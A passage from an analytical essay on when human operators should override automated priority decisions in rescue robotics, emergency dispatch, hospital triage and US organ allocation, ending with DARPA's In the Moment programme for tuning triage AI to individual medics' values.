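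In *HRI Challenges Influencing Low Usage of Robotic Systems in Disaster Response*, Hoque, Riya and Sun (2024) also call for fixed protocols for interrupted communication, but they present no data on which works best. They consider it impractical to train rescue teams for every possible disaster, which is a good reason to give operators a simple default they can remember.

Handing control back to the operator is difficult too. Reinmund and colleagues cite the researcher Mica Endsley's "automation conundrum": the more reliable an automated system becomes, the less likely its supervisors are to know what they need to know when they have to take over. An operator who has watched the robot make 30 good choices may be badly prepared to judge the next one.

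### What the screen should show

The only information DARPA required teams to show on the medics' screens was each casualty's location, whether the case was urgent, and any severe bleeding or trouble breathing. This helps a medic find someone to treat, but it isn't enough to challenge the priority order because it leaves out how certain each assessment is, how old the reading is and who is next.

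An operator's screen should show the next three or four pickups instead of all 34 casualties. Each entry should include a recent picture, the time of the last assessment, and the estimated chance of survival if the robot comes now or one trip later. A flagged case should appear at the top with the reason for the flag, for example "no breathing on camera, voice on microphone", and a countdown to the default action. The screen should also show whether the link is working, because a frozen map can look like a live one where nothing is changing.

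Verhagen's experiment compared three kinds of explanation. All three showed the options and the predicted moral sensitivity. One also showed each factor's contribution to the prediction, and another showed the possible good and bad consequences of each option. Participants took decisions back more often when they saw the consequences, although the overall effect was small. Showing the factors' contributions made no clear difference. The result favours a screen that shows what could happen to B and C over one that lists the weights of pulse and breathing rate, but intervening more often does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

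Interfaces also need tests with people who use them. In another of Verhagen's studies, a robot proposed three places to search and the operator picked one, while a blurred camera imitated smoke. The four people who used the system in person liked it, but 26 people who only watched videos rated it worse than direct steering on workload, awareness of the situation and usability. The groups were small and the methods differed, so the study doesn't show whether the system is better than direct steering. It suggests, though, that an authority shouldn't choose an interface based on a demonstration video.

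### Entering an override

Suppose the operator drags C to the top of the list. Before the robot turns, the screen should show who pays for the change:

| Casualty | Order B, C, A | Order C, B, A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Third, 0.80 | Third, 0.80 | None |
| B | First, 0.70 | Second, 0.40 | −0.30 |
| C | Second, 0.20 | First, 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Expected survivors | 1.70 | 1.50 | −0.20 |

The operator may still choose C, but will know what B loses as a result. In a list of 34, moving someone from 20th place to first pushes 19 people down. The screen can't usefully show them all, so it should show how many there are and which one or two lose the most.

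Operators often agree with the decision rule but want to correct a fact. Suppose B has climbed onto a roof and is now fairly safe, with a survival chance of 0.70 at 10 minutes, 0.68 at 20 and 0.66 at 30. An operator who swaps B and C gets the order C, B, A, with 1.78 expected survivors. If the operator instead enters "B is on a roof", the software recalculates and produces the order C, A, B, which is slightly better at 1.81. The system should therefore let operators both correct information about a casualty and change the order directly.

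The operator should also give a reason, since an auditor or C's family may later ask for one. Four buttons would cover most cases: new information, sensor error, blocked route, and disagreement with the rule. The robot should act as soon as the operator confirms the change, and the operator can add details by voice afterwards. A compulsory text box that held the robot for 20 seconds would reduce the expected number of survivors by about 0.015. The decision log should record the old order, the new one, the reason, and what the screen showed at the time.

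After an override, the operator may see no effect for several minutes. Zhang (2022) studied such delays in a simulated search and rescue for a master's thesis, *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*. Explanations improved participants' awareness of the situation, especially of what would happen next, but did not make them feel more in control. The screen should therefore confirm that the robot has received the command and show the new arrival times. Otherwise, an operator who is unsure whether the first command worked may send a second one that contradicts it.

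### The robot that saved neither

Changing priorities frequently can be worse than keeping to a mediocre choice. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested a small wheeled robot that could keep others out of danger. Every half second, it simulated about 30 possible actions ten seconds ahead and took the one that best protected the others. When a second robot, acting as a proxy for a human, drove towards a virtual hole in the floor, the rescuer moved into its path and made it swerve away every time.

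The team then sent two proxies towards the hole from equal distances. They gave the rescuer no rule for choosing between them, partly because, as Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, explains, they thought ethicists should decide on such a rule. Winfield reports these results for 33 runs:

| Proxies saved | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

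The counts add up to 33 runs. The robot rescued at least one proxy in about 58% of them and both in 9%, which matches the paper's percentages. In the 14 failures, the robot had time to save one proxy. It started towards one, detected the danger to the other, changed course and reached neither in time.

The robot saved 22 of 66 proxies in total. Even without better moral judgement, it would have saved at least 33 if it had picked one at random each time and stayed with that choice, assuming it could always reach the one it picked.

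This happened because the controller kept no memory of its earlier choice. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, points out that it could change its decision every half second. The team deliberately set up an evenly balanced choice, so the 42% does not estimate how often rescue robots would fail. Dithering is not always fatal. In *Could we make a moral machine*, Winfield shows a later trial in which an indecisive robot could save both. But near ties will occur in real rescues, and new readings will keep changing which choice ranks first.

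A rescue robot can avoid this by switching only when the gain exceeds the loss from turning around. Suppose the robot is two minutes into its trip to B when new readings favour C, and it has to return to its starting point first. The detour wastes four minutes, and at 0.045 expected survivors lost per minute, that is a loss of 0.18. The robot should turn back only if the new order would save more than 0.18 additional expected survivors, plus a margin for errors in the estimates.

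A system can also stick too rigidly to a rescue order. In Texas, RoboScout's late review found three people with hidden bleeding. A system can keep reassessing everyone but, except when a change is large, update the order only at natural break points, such as when the robot has delivered one casualty and is about to leave for the next.

If the software recalculates every half second, it could undo an operator's override before the robot has moved a metre. The override should therefore stay in force until the robot completes the action or the operator withdraws it. If C's condition changes in the meantime, the system should alert the operator but leave the order as it is.

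## Do human overrides make rescue decisions better?

Overrides help when the operator has information the system lacks. When the operator has the same evidence or less, overrides do little good on average and can do harm. There is almost no data on this from rescue robots, so the evidence comes from mock evacuations, emergency calls, hospital triage and, on a much larger scale, organ transplants.

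### How sure the operator has to be

In the flood example, the robot is about to leave for B when someone reports by radio that a boat has already picked B up. The operator could send the robot to C and then A, leaving B until last in case the report is wrong.

| | Keep B, C, A | Switch to C, A, B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report true (A and C only) | 1.00 | 1.15 | +0.15 |
| Report false (all three) | 1.70 | 1.25 | −0.45 |

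If *p* is the chance that the report is true, the override gains 0.15 × *p* and loses 0.45 × (1 − *p*) on average. It pays only if

*p* > 0.45 / (0.15 + 0.45) = 0.75.

In general, the operator needs to be at least *L* / (*G* + *L*) certain, where *G* is the gain if they are right and *L* is the loss if they are wrong. The same formula sets the threshold for a red pin.

A radio report that sounds reliable can still be less than 75% likely to be true. Suppose that in 100 floods like this one, a boat has already picked B up in 10, and the radio correctly reports it in 9 of those. In 4 of the other 90, someone confuses B with another person and wrongly reports that B has been rescued. Of the 13 reports, 9 are true, or 69%.

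The operator can also go to C first but keep B second. That order gives 1.10 expected survivors if the report is true and 1.50 if it is false, and it is the best of the three options when *p* is between about 67% and 83%. Checking the report first may be better still. At 75%, a radio call that settled the question in one minute would give about 1.27 expected survivors, compared with 1.20 for going to C and then B, and 1.18 for either of the other options.

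The same reasoning applies to an operator's whole record. Suppose a system chooses correctly in 90 of 100 cases, and the operator reverses 6 of the 10 wrong choices but also 9 of the 90 right ones. This operator is six times as likely to reverse a wrong choice as a right one, yet makes the results worse if all errors are equally serious. With a system that is right 95 times in 100, an operator who reversed choices at the same rates would fix 3 errors and cause 9 or 10. As systems improve, operators have to become more selective for their overrides to improve the results.

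### Following a robot that has already failed

Some people don't override a machine even when they have good reason to. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided each participant to a room in a non-emergency task. Artificial smoke and a fire alarm then created a mock emergency, and the participant could follow the robot's directions or leave another way. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it navigate badly.

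The team also tested other kinds of failure. TechRadar's *In an emergency, humans are too trusting of robots* reports that there were 42 volunteers in total, most of them college students, and that people followed the robot even after some had heard it had broken down.

The participants may have guessed that a university would not put them in a real fire, so following the robot may have seemed harmless. They were also evacuees with a few seconds to decide, whereas a rescue operator has training and a screen full of information. The experiment is ten years old, but Alan Wagner, one of its authors, described further studies in a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, and still concluded that people tend to rely on robots when they should not. Trust was also the main reason that participants in Verhagen's fire simulation gave for not intervening, though that robot had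 not failed in front of them.

### Ignoring an alert that was right

Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen made the opposite error. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Software monitored emergency calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability crossed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it.

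The main analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests, all of which the software had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised the other 22 arrests in the first group and acted about 20 seconds sooner on average.

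The team planned the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with anything from two fewer arrests recognised per hundred to seven more. Recognising an arrest is only a step towards survival, which was not one of the trial's outcomes.

The dispatchers had reason to be sceptical, because about 82% of the alerts were false. Acting on all of them, including the suppressed ones, would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. This is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest. When the software flagged a call and the dispatcher treated it as something less serious, the alert was correct only about 3% of the time.

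A dispatcher who ignores such an alert will therefore nearly always be right, but the rare mistake can be fatal. If the service considers a missed arrest more than 28 times as bad as an unnecessary ambulance, it should want dispatchers to follow every alert. Most services would probably judge a missed arrest to be that much worse while they have ambulances to spare. A dispatcher cannot weigh the two harms during a call, so the service should decide their relative weight in advance.

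The tool also gave no reasons, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. A dispatcher could not tell whether it had picked up a description of gasping or misheard a word. Blomberg and colleagues later thought they should have trained the dispatchers more, and they also wanted a model with fewer false alarms. Speech software has improved greatly since 2019. If a newer tool halved false alerts without missing more arrests, the ratio would fall to about 14 ambulances per arrest. That would give dispatchers a better reason to comply than another training session would.

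### Nurses with a second opinion

Triage nurses seem to have done better with machine advice. Taylor and colleagues studied a tool that suggests an urgency level and leaves the choice to the nurse. Their study in NEJM AI covered 174,648 visits to three emergency departments, according to the medical website iatroX. After the tool was introduced, nurses identified 83.1% of critical patients at triage, up from 78.8%, so the share they missed fell by about a fifth. The median time from arrival to the first care area fell from 12 minutes to 8.

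These figures show an association, but staffing, patient numbers or other procedures may have changed at the same time as the software. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), a later economic evaluation of the TriageGO tool, lists several of the study's authors under the company Danaher Diagnostics. An independent randomised trial would be much more convincing.

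Even if the tool caused the whole improvement, the result would show only that nurses with software do better than nurses alone. It would not show that the nurses' overrides helped, because the software was not also tested without a nurse. A study at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, comes closer to that question. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that researchers had a model and over 500 nurses predict which patients would need admission, on nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals. The model had been trained on more than a million past visits. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve accuracy.

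The nurses had met the patients, but they may have added little to the model's predictions because most of what they noticed was already in the record, or because their extra knowledge and extra errors cancelled out. Predicting admission is also a different task from spotting a patient who is about to collapse. An average over 50,000 visits could hide a few cases in which a nurse noticed something decisive.

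### Green's case against relying on oversight

Governments often treat a human reviewer as a safeguard in itself. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). The version published in 2022 surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green found that the evidence suggests reviewers cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. The policies can then make matters worse by making a faulty algorithm seem trustworthy and by letting agencies and vendors blame the reviewer when it does harm.

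Green would instead put the burden on the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public could review and approve the plan. A rescue authority that followed this advice would have to test its operators on replayed incidents, some with planted errors, and count how many errors they corrected and how many good decisions they made worse. Writing "a trained operator can override the robot" in its safety case would not be enough.

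The Copenhagen trial and the evacuation experiment both support Green's doubts about reviewers in general. Those doubts apply less well to someone with evidence the software lacks, such as the medic in the Virginia rehearsal who found a hidden second wound. Green's critique also covers many kinds of government decisions. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Green's 2025 comment in the Financial Times that reviewers often have many cases and little time. An operator with 44 seconds per casualty is in much the same position.

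### When US officials stopped following the transplant list

The largest body of evidence on overriding a priority order comes from organ transplants in the United States. Software ranks the compatible patients for each donor organ, and one of 55 nonprofit *organ procurement organisations* offers it to them in that order through their hospitals. GAO's *Organ Transplantation* (2026), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, explains that the first hospital generally has an hour to accept provisionally or refuse, and each later one has 30 minutes. If ten hospitals in a row used their full time and refused, five and a half hours would pass.

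An organisation that fears losing the organ can skip ahead to a hospital more likely to take it. Officials call this *allocation out of sequence*. It is usually done through an "open offer", which lets the chosen hospital give the organ to any of its patients. About 2.2% of transplanted organs went out of sequence in 2018, according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile Index Rescoring*. By 2024, GAO put the share at 19%.

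The change was even steeper for kidneys. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reports about 330 out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6% of all deceased-donor kidney transplants that year. Officials also started skipping patients much higher on the list. Half of the skips began before position 466 in 2020 and before position 29 in 2024.

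Liyanage, Akizhanov and colleagues (2024), in *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation*, found that organisations' rates of out-of-sequence allocation ranged from 0% to 43% in 2022 and 2023. A third of the kidneys allocated this way had first been refused at least 100 times, which fits the idea of a last resort, but 4.5% had never been refused. The organisations shared the same list and national rules, so differences this large suggest that local habits mattered as well as the organs.

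### The reasons officials gave

Procurement organisations say they skip patients to save organs. In *Organ transplant system 'in chaos' as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), a New York Times investigation that ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Dorrie Dils, who led the organisations' association, admitted that the public believes they follow the list, but said the practice "speaks to the desperation of making sure that organ gets transplanted". The government increased the pressure on the organisations when it decided to grade them on the number of organs they placed and to replace the worst performers from 2026. But hospitals, which regulators judge by how well their patients do, often refuse imperfect organs.

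New rules added to the pressure in 2021 by widening the area within which kidneys count as local, so each kidney led to more offers to more hospitals. Organisations were also recovering more organs from older and sicker donors. Jesse Schold, a co-author of the study by Yu and colleagues, told CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, that officials are often "just trying to find a home" for a kidney.

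A decision to skip patients can be well informed. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* describes how a hospital might pass over its own higher-ranked patients because its doctors judge that they would do better to wait for another kidney, while the patient they choose needs this one now. The doctors would then be using knowledge the ranking lacks. But an official who makes an open offer is choosing a hospital, and may know nothing about the patients who are skipped or the one who receives the kidney.

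### Who lost their place

Marcus Edsall-Parr was 15 and first in line for a kidney that his doctor called a perfect match, but it went to a man 3,557 places further down the list. Damon Gault was eighth on the list for a heart in Los Angeles in 2023. The procurement organisation, OneLegacy, tried to place it with two patients and then made an open offer to a hospital, which gave the heart to the 115th patient on the list, a woman in stable condition. Gault died six weeks later. OneLegacy said it had less than 12 hours to find a recipient, and that the hospital was already sending a surgeon for the same donor's lungs.

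The Times counted more than 1,200 patients in a five-year period who were skipped when they were near the top of a list and later died. Some of their doctors would have refused the organ, so skipping caused fewer deaths than that, but nobody knows how many. Patients rarely learn that they were skipped, so they cannot object.

Yu and colleagues found a good way to see who gained. They looked at 4,313 donors whose two kidneys took different routes, one by the list and one by skipping:

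| | Kidney that followed the list | Kidney that skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's median place on the list | 9 | 462 |
| Median years on dialysis, if any | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Transplant before dialysis began | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Recipient had private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Recipient was Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Median hours in cold storage | 19.4 | 24.1 |

The people who benefited from skipping had spent less time on dialysis and more often had private insurance. This could happen without anyone intending it, because if officials call the hospitals that accept kidneys fastest, those hospitals' patients benefit, whoever they are. Liyanage and colleagues found that the hospitals that received a disproportionate share had more white and more educated patients on their waiting lists. The studies differ on the sex of individual recipients. Yu and colleagues found more men among the patients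 who received kidneys through skipping, while Liyanage and colleagues found more women, probably because one team compared them with the recipients of the partner kidneys and the other with the patients whom officials had passed over.

### Did skipping save organs?

Mohan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities*, found that skipping patients had no appreciable effect on the share of kidneys that hospitals used between 2020 and 2023, even as the practice rose from 2.3% to 15.8% of kidney transplants. Had it saved thousands of organs from waste, it might have been worth some unfairness. Of the kidneys placed out of sequence, 41% were in the better half on the standard quality index. Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Health Equity*, a law firm's summary of a study of the same years, reports that the proportion of discarded kidneys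 rose by 6.8%.

The national trend is weak evidence by itself, because organisations were recovering more marginal kidneys in those years and discards might have risen faster without skipping.

The paired kidneys provide a better test because both came from the same donor and were usually of similar quality. In every pair, one kidney was placed through the list. If officials were struggling to find any hospital willing to take the second, they could have offered it to the hospital that had just accepted the first, but only 14% of the second kidneys went there. A hospital may not want to take the same risk twice, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and one kidney may have had an injury that the data do not show. Neither the recipients' survival nor the kidneys' survival differed significantly between kidneys placed through the list and those placed by skipping it. The longer time in cold storage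 may have been a reason for skipping the list as well as a result of it.

The best evidence for the officials is that, on average, the kidneys they allocated out of list order were harder to place. *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys* (Guan, Studnia and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 19,695 donors to predict whether all of a donor's kidneys would go unused, and tested it on 6,090 later donors. By the time the organs went into cold storage, the average predicted risk was 22% for donors whose kidneys were allocated in list order, 40% for those with at least one kidney allocated out of order, and 72% for those whose kidneys all went unused.

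Taken at face value, a 40% risk of non-use means that skipping the list saves at most about 40 of every 100 such donors' kidneys and takes the other 60 from people higher on the list. The number saved could be higher, because the model was trained on data from a system in which skipping had already rescued some kidneys. It could also be much lower, because skipping ahead does not guarantee that anyone will accept the kidney. The records do not show whether officials tried to skip the list for kidneys that went unused. Liyanage and colleagues concluded that the available data could not determine how skipping affects organ use.

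That gap is remarkable after thousands of overrides a year. The evidence does not rule out that skipping patients saved some organs, but it is unlikely to have saved enough to justify how often it was done. Some skips probably saved a kidney, while many others probably only changed who received it.

### The repairs of 2025 and 2026

A peer review committee was supposed to check the exceptions, but it closed more than 99.5% of cases without action, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Organ groups, hospitals skirt transplant waiting lists*, usually reasoning that the organ would otherwise have been wasted. Officials had given this general reason so often that it no longer helped show whether skipping a patient was justified.

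On 21 February 2025 the federal agency in charge, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), rejected that reason. HRSA (2025) wrote that the exception for wastage lets a hospital that has already received an organ give it to someone else, but only if that organ would otherwise go to waste, and does not allow procurement organisations to skip patients. The agency ordered the transplant network to define what counts as an "offer", ban offers made to hospitals instead of named patients, and propose a way for the public to see how often patients are skipped. It also noted that some offers went out by personal phone and text message, where auditors could not see them.

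The override records were also inadequate. In a letter that May, HRSA noted a large increase since 2021 in skips that officials had filed under "Other, specify". In July, HRSA warned that a draft policy on faster placement might be impossible to enforce, because the computer system could not show how long an organ had been cold when an official first offered it out of sequence. A rescue authority could make the same mistake if it allowed overrides "when B's condition is stable" but did not log the reading that showed B was stable.

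A public dashboard followed on 27 August 2025. It showed that 15.2% of allocations were out of sequence that June, down from 19% for 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. By January 2026 the agency had compliance reports for every procurement organisation and three draft proposals, including one for a fast route for hard-to-place kidneys, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026).

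The network changed the lung score separately in spring 2026 to shorten travel distances, and HRSA's *June 2026 update* (2026) invited comments on further changes. In a February letter, the patient group Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and others complained that the network had overridden the unanimous advice of its lung experts. They also argued that the problem had largely resolved itself.

The reforms were still unfinished late in 2026. HRSA's *August 2026 update* (2026) mentions no final rule on skipping. KSAT's *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine shows the US organ transplant* (2026) reports that in October some procurement organisations were in court to block closures under the grading system that had helped to cause the problem. About one in five donated organs still went unused.

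The first results do not suggest that less skipping led to more waste. The Kidney Transplant Collaborative (2026), a nonprofit, reported that the kidney discard rate fell in 2025. But deceased donations also fell, and hospitals performed 116 fewer kidney transplants than in 2024. The group attributed that decline to public mistrust after reports that staff had prepared patients for organ retrieval despite signs of life (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Because there were fewer and perhaps different kidneys to place, one year's discard rate cannot show whether the reforms worked.

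### Putting the operator's knowledge into the ranking

Guan and colleagues also found that doctors' judgements improved the predictions. When a hospital refuses a kidney for more than five patients at once, the problem is probably the kidney rather than the match with any one patient. A model given early refusals but not the biopsy did slightly better than one given the biopsy but not the refusals (AUROC of 0.90 against 0.88). Officials can see these refusals as they arrive, but the standard quality index leaves them out. An earlier experiment used that index to speed up offers and did not increase the use of kidneys.

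Knowledge that recurs in this way can become an input to the ranking. The network could publish a threshold for the predicted risk and send every kidney above it down the fast route, instead of letting each official decide when a kidney looks hopeless. Refusals may introduce doctors' biases into the model, as Guan and colleagues admit, but an auditor could test for those biases far more easily than for the private reasons behind thousands of phone calls.

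A rescue authority can do the same with its decision logs. If operators keep overriding the robot because it misclassifies people on roofs as people in the water, the developer should correct the estimate. But the robot's sensors may never detect the boat that picked up B. If an operator hears about the boat on the radio, that report is worth acting on as long as it is reliable enough to meet the 75% threshold.

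## Should operators have the final say, and on what grounds?

Suppose the operator in the flood knows A and sends the robot to A first as a favour. The order becomes A, B, C, which raises A's chance of survival from 0.80 to 0.90 but lowers the expected number of survivors from 1.70 to 1.40. Hardly anyone would defend this override, but an operator who sends the robot elsewhere because a boat has already picked up B is using the same power. A rescue authority that grants this power therefore has to decide what operators may use it for.

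### New facts and different values

An operator who reports the boat corrects the information the decision rule uses, while one who does A a favour replaces the rule. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the published rule would have produced the new order if the software had had the operator's information. It would have if that information was that B is on a roof, but not if it was that A is the operator's cousin, because the rule gives no weight to family ties.

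Some personal facts pass this test. If A is a doctor who could treat the others on the bank, collecting A first might help B and C. Without that help, the order A, B, C yields 0.30 fewer expected survivors, so A's help would have to raise B and C's combined chances of survival by more than 0.30.

Overrides based on values can also be sincere. An operator who believes in "sickest first", as many thoughtful people do, might send the robot to C. But B would then come first on Monday and second on Tuesday, depending on who was on duty, although the authority had told residents that one rule applied on both days. An operator who wants a different rule should argue for it before the flood, when residents can join the debate.

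An auditor cannot distinguish these cases using only the list. "First found, first served" also produces the order A, B, C, so a choice made as a favour can look like one made on principle unless the decision log contains the reason.

### A human must always decide

Officials with recent experience of war defend human authority. Khaleej Times' *'People make the call'* (2026) describes a panel in the United Arab Emirates at which Saif Al Dhaheri, who directs the country's National Operations Center, said people still made the decisions when responding to missiles and drones, often with just 90 seconds to act. Oleksandr Balanutsa, Ukraine's ambassador and a former deputy defence minister, said AI could advise but not decide, and that responsibility for following a wrong recommendation lies with "the person who presses the button".

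A German government commission gave a more philosophical argument in its report on self-driving cars, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Its eighth rule holds that a choice between one life and another depends on the actual situation, including how the people in it behave, so nobody can program it in a way that is ethically beyond question. Courts can judge a driver afterwards in light of the circumstances, and a programmer cannot turn such judgements into general instructions beforehand.

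The public may find it reassuring for operators to have the final say. Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now?* reports that survey respondents were far more comfortable with medical AI when it came with oversight and human judgement. The survey concerned ordinary care, where a doctor usually has time to think, so its findings may not apply to urgent rescue decisions.

The commission's argument shows that a fixed rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, but not that a hurried operator will do better. Ben Kite, a former head of British defence intelligence who spoke on the same panel as Al Dhaheri, said that failures in a crisis rarely come from a lack of information and that people's biases grow stronger under pressure. Evidence on overrides suggests that operators help mainly when they know something the system does not.

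Al Dhaheri would automate low-level responses and leave decisions with serious consequences to people. That is sensible in a command centre that also handles power cuts, but it saves a triage operator little work, because almost any change near the top of the list can lead to a death.

"A human decides" can also mean that someone chose the rule in advance. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told The Washington Times (2024) that someone would always be accountable, but that keeping a human in the loop for every autonomous decision was no longer possible. The newspaper reported that the department read its 2023 policy as allowing human judgement to replace human beings. This keeps people responsible for the rule, but it would hardly satisfy Balanutsa, who argued that a person should make the decision itself.

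Respect for the operator's freedom is a weak reason for giving operators the final say. The German commission defended a driver's freedom to make unreasonable choices and rejected any principle that always puts safety before freedom. But a driver who takes back the wheel shares the risk, while an operator who overrides a rescue robot imposes it on the person waiting for rescue.

### Overrides for stated reasons only

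The law of war offers a model for a narrower power. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows priority in treatment only for urgent medical reasons. The International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook states the rule as medical reasons "and not nationality". A military medic therefore has wide discretion to judge how badly someone is hurt but may not favor one side's wounded.

A rescue authority could give operators the same kind of discretion. They could correct a pulse reading, report a blocked road or move someone up because a camera shows fresh bleeding, but they could not act on sympathy, rank or blame. This would rule out favours while keeping the overrides most likely to help.

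Operators can lie about their reasons. Transplant officials cited "saving the organ" so routinely that it no longer distinguished good exceptions from bad ones. Requiring a factual reason still makes some favours hard to disguise. To make the rule put A first, the operator would have to claim that A's chance falls by more than 0.30 in the first ten minutes of waiting and by more than 0.40 over twenty, when the real figures are 0.05 and 0.10. If the camera recording showed A calm and alert, that claim would look absurd.

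An operator can do someone a smaller favour by falsifying an estimate only slightly. For example, lowering A's estimated chance at 30 minutes to 0.74 is enough to move A ahead of C. Auditors should therefore pay special attention to overrides of near ties.

### A published order that binds everyone

People who fear favouritism may want no exceptions, because if nobody can change the list, nobody can have a friend moved up it. Seattle's dialysis committee had no formal criteria by which anyone could detect favouritism, and American transplant officials came to use a once-rare exception for a fifth of all allocations.

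In the debate about machines, the closest argument for this view comes from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, although it was not writing about favouritism or rescue. The commission thought that programming cars to minimise casualties could be justified if it reduced every road user's risk equally. Before an accident, nobody knows who the victims will be, so the rule is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone although it will injure a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

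The flood example shows how the argument would apply to rescue. Suppose each resident is equally likely to end up as A, B or C. Their chance of survival is then about 57% under "most expected survivors", 50% under "sickest first" and 47% under "first found, first served", so they have good reason to choose "most expected survivors" and to want it enforced. Now suppose A's place always went to someone with a friend at the controls. The others would be equally likely to be B or C, and favouring A would cut their average chance from 45% to 25%.

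However, some residents can guess which casualty they are likely to be. Someone with a serious chronic illness may expect to be C, who would do better under "sickest first". The rule does not lower everyone's risk equally, so it does not meet the commission's condition. A rescue authority would need another justification for holding this resident to the rule, such as the public reasons and chance to object that Daniels and Sabin require.

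A binding list also fails when the facts change. If a boat has picked up B and nobody may alter the order, the robot spends ten minutes going to empty water while C gets worse. Defenders of strict equality can avoid this by making the rule binding instead of the list. The operator would enter "B already rescued", and the software would calculate a new order.

This version is close to allowing overrides for stated reasons, with the advantage that an operator who can only enter facts cannot choose who benefits from them. But the software will not have a field for every relevant fact, because its developer cannot foresee every flood. If a dam upstream is about to break, the operator may need to reorder the list by hand. The authority should allow that, provided the operator records a reason and the decision is reviewed afterwards.

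### When the machine has to act alone

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI that acts without human oversight is urgently needed where decisions take seconds and a review would cause unacceptable delay. The German commission accepted a limited version of this for cars. If an emergency leaves no time to hand control to the driver, the vehicle should keep control until it reaches a safe state.

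The same reasoning is persuasive when a robot loses its radio link on the way to B. Making it wait for permission would harm B without letting any human decide.

Time pressure justifies less autonomy than it may seem to. A delay of seconds may matter for the first departure, or for a casualty with severe bleeding, but an operator with a working link can review later trips while the robot is busy with earlier ones.

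The need for speed also does not determine which values the machine should apply. A robot cut off from its operator could follow the published rule or try to do what that operator would have done. DARPA has studied the second option for several years.

### DARPA's In the Moment programme

In March 2022 DARPA invited proposals for software that could make difficult triage decisions, and it excluded approaches that needed a human to make or monitor those decisions. The call, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), defines a difficult decision as one where trusted experts disagree, no right answer exists, and time, resources and values conflict. Matt Turek, who managed the programme, nevertheless expected it to support both fully automatic systems and systems that people could override, according to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023).

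DARPA had three reasons for wanting to model individual people:

- Developers usually test software against correct answers. If experts disagree, there are none to test against, so trust needs another basis.
- A rule that developers fix in advance cannot follow a commander's intent, which changes between missions and sometimes during one.
- The senior doctor at a field hospital would probably be held responsible for the machine's decisions, so the machine should decide as that doctor would.

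Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust for this purpose as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. The programme set out to test whether people delegate more readily to a machine that resembles them. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, list the four attributes they measured:

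| Attribute | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | The medic gives more weight to whether patients are to blame for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | The medic favours patients with closer ties to his or her own unit |
| Personal safety | The medic gives more weight to his or her own safety |
| Search or stay | The medic is readier to look for more casualties instead of treating those already found |

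To tune a machine, researchers first give a medic invented scenarios and score the answers on these attributes. In the system built by Kitware, one of the contractors, a language model then rates how strongly each possible action expresses each attribute. The system uses simple arithmetic to pick the action closest to the medic's scores, as Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains.

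In an invented example with one attribute, affiliation focus, two soldiers have similar wounds. The model scores "treat the soldier from my unit" at 0.9 and "treat the soldier from another unit" at 0.2. The machine chooses the action whose score is closer to the medic's own, so it treats the outsider first if the medic's score is 0.3 and the comrade first if it is 0.8, even though the patients are the same.

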